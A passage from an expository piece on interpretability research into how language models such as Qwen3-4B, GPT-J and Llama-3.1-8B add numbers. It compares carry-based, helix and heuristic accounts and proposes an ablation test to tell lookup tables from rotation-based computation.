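Adding long numbers seems to require something closer to carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. In the last layer, the activations varied smoothly with what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential, which is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, it would be (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number, where a small disturbance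 could change the carry.

Differences like this may come from how a model splits numbers into tokens. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), tokenization determines whether models trained on addition from scratch develop periodic representations. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on the training method.

These 2026 studies cover only open models with up to about eight billion parameters. No one seems to have published a trace of how a newer Claude model or any other current frontier model does addition, so we don't know whether any of the three accounts fits those models.

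### Whether the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. The camps disagree even about the same models, since Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from the level of detail at which they describe a model. A unit that responds to results ending in 5, taken alone, is a heuristic, but its activation is also a wave with period 10, which a helix can supply. The clusters of units in Llama-3.1-8B fit both descriptions.

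The helix is also compatible with the two paths in Claude, since its short periods determine the last digit and its long ones the rough size. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar division in a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, where MLPs approximate the size and attention layers handle the remainders. GPT-J's mistakes also fit this division, since 74% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, with the right last digit but the wrong size. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carries caused these errors and found no evidence that they did.

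The main disagreement is over how a model combines the two numbers. A table stores 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 as separate facts, while a rotation computes both by one rule. One could test this by removing the units that respond most to 6 + 9 and comparing the model's answers to 36 + 59 and 37 + 58. If the model uses a table, it should get the first sum wrong and still get the second right, although both equal 95. If it uses a rotation, the removal should impair many pairs of digits, by an amount that changes gradually around the circle.

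The removal has to happen where the sum first forms, such as layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J or layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, because all three accounts predict that later layers contain the sum. The existing results don't settle the matter. Nikankin and colleagues grouped prompts by patterns in one number or in the result, rather than by pairs of digits. Feucht and colleagues identified periods from activation plots that average over all prompts with the same sum, which hides any difference between 36 + 59 and 37 + 58.
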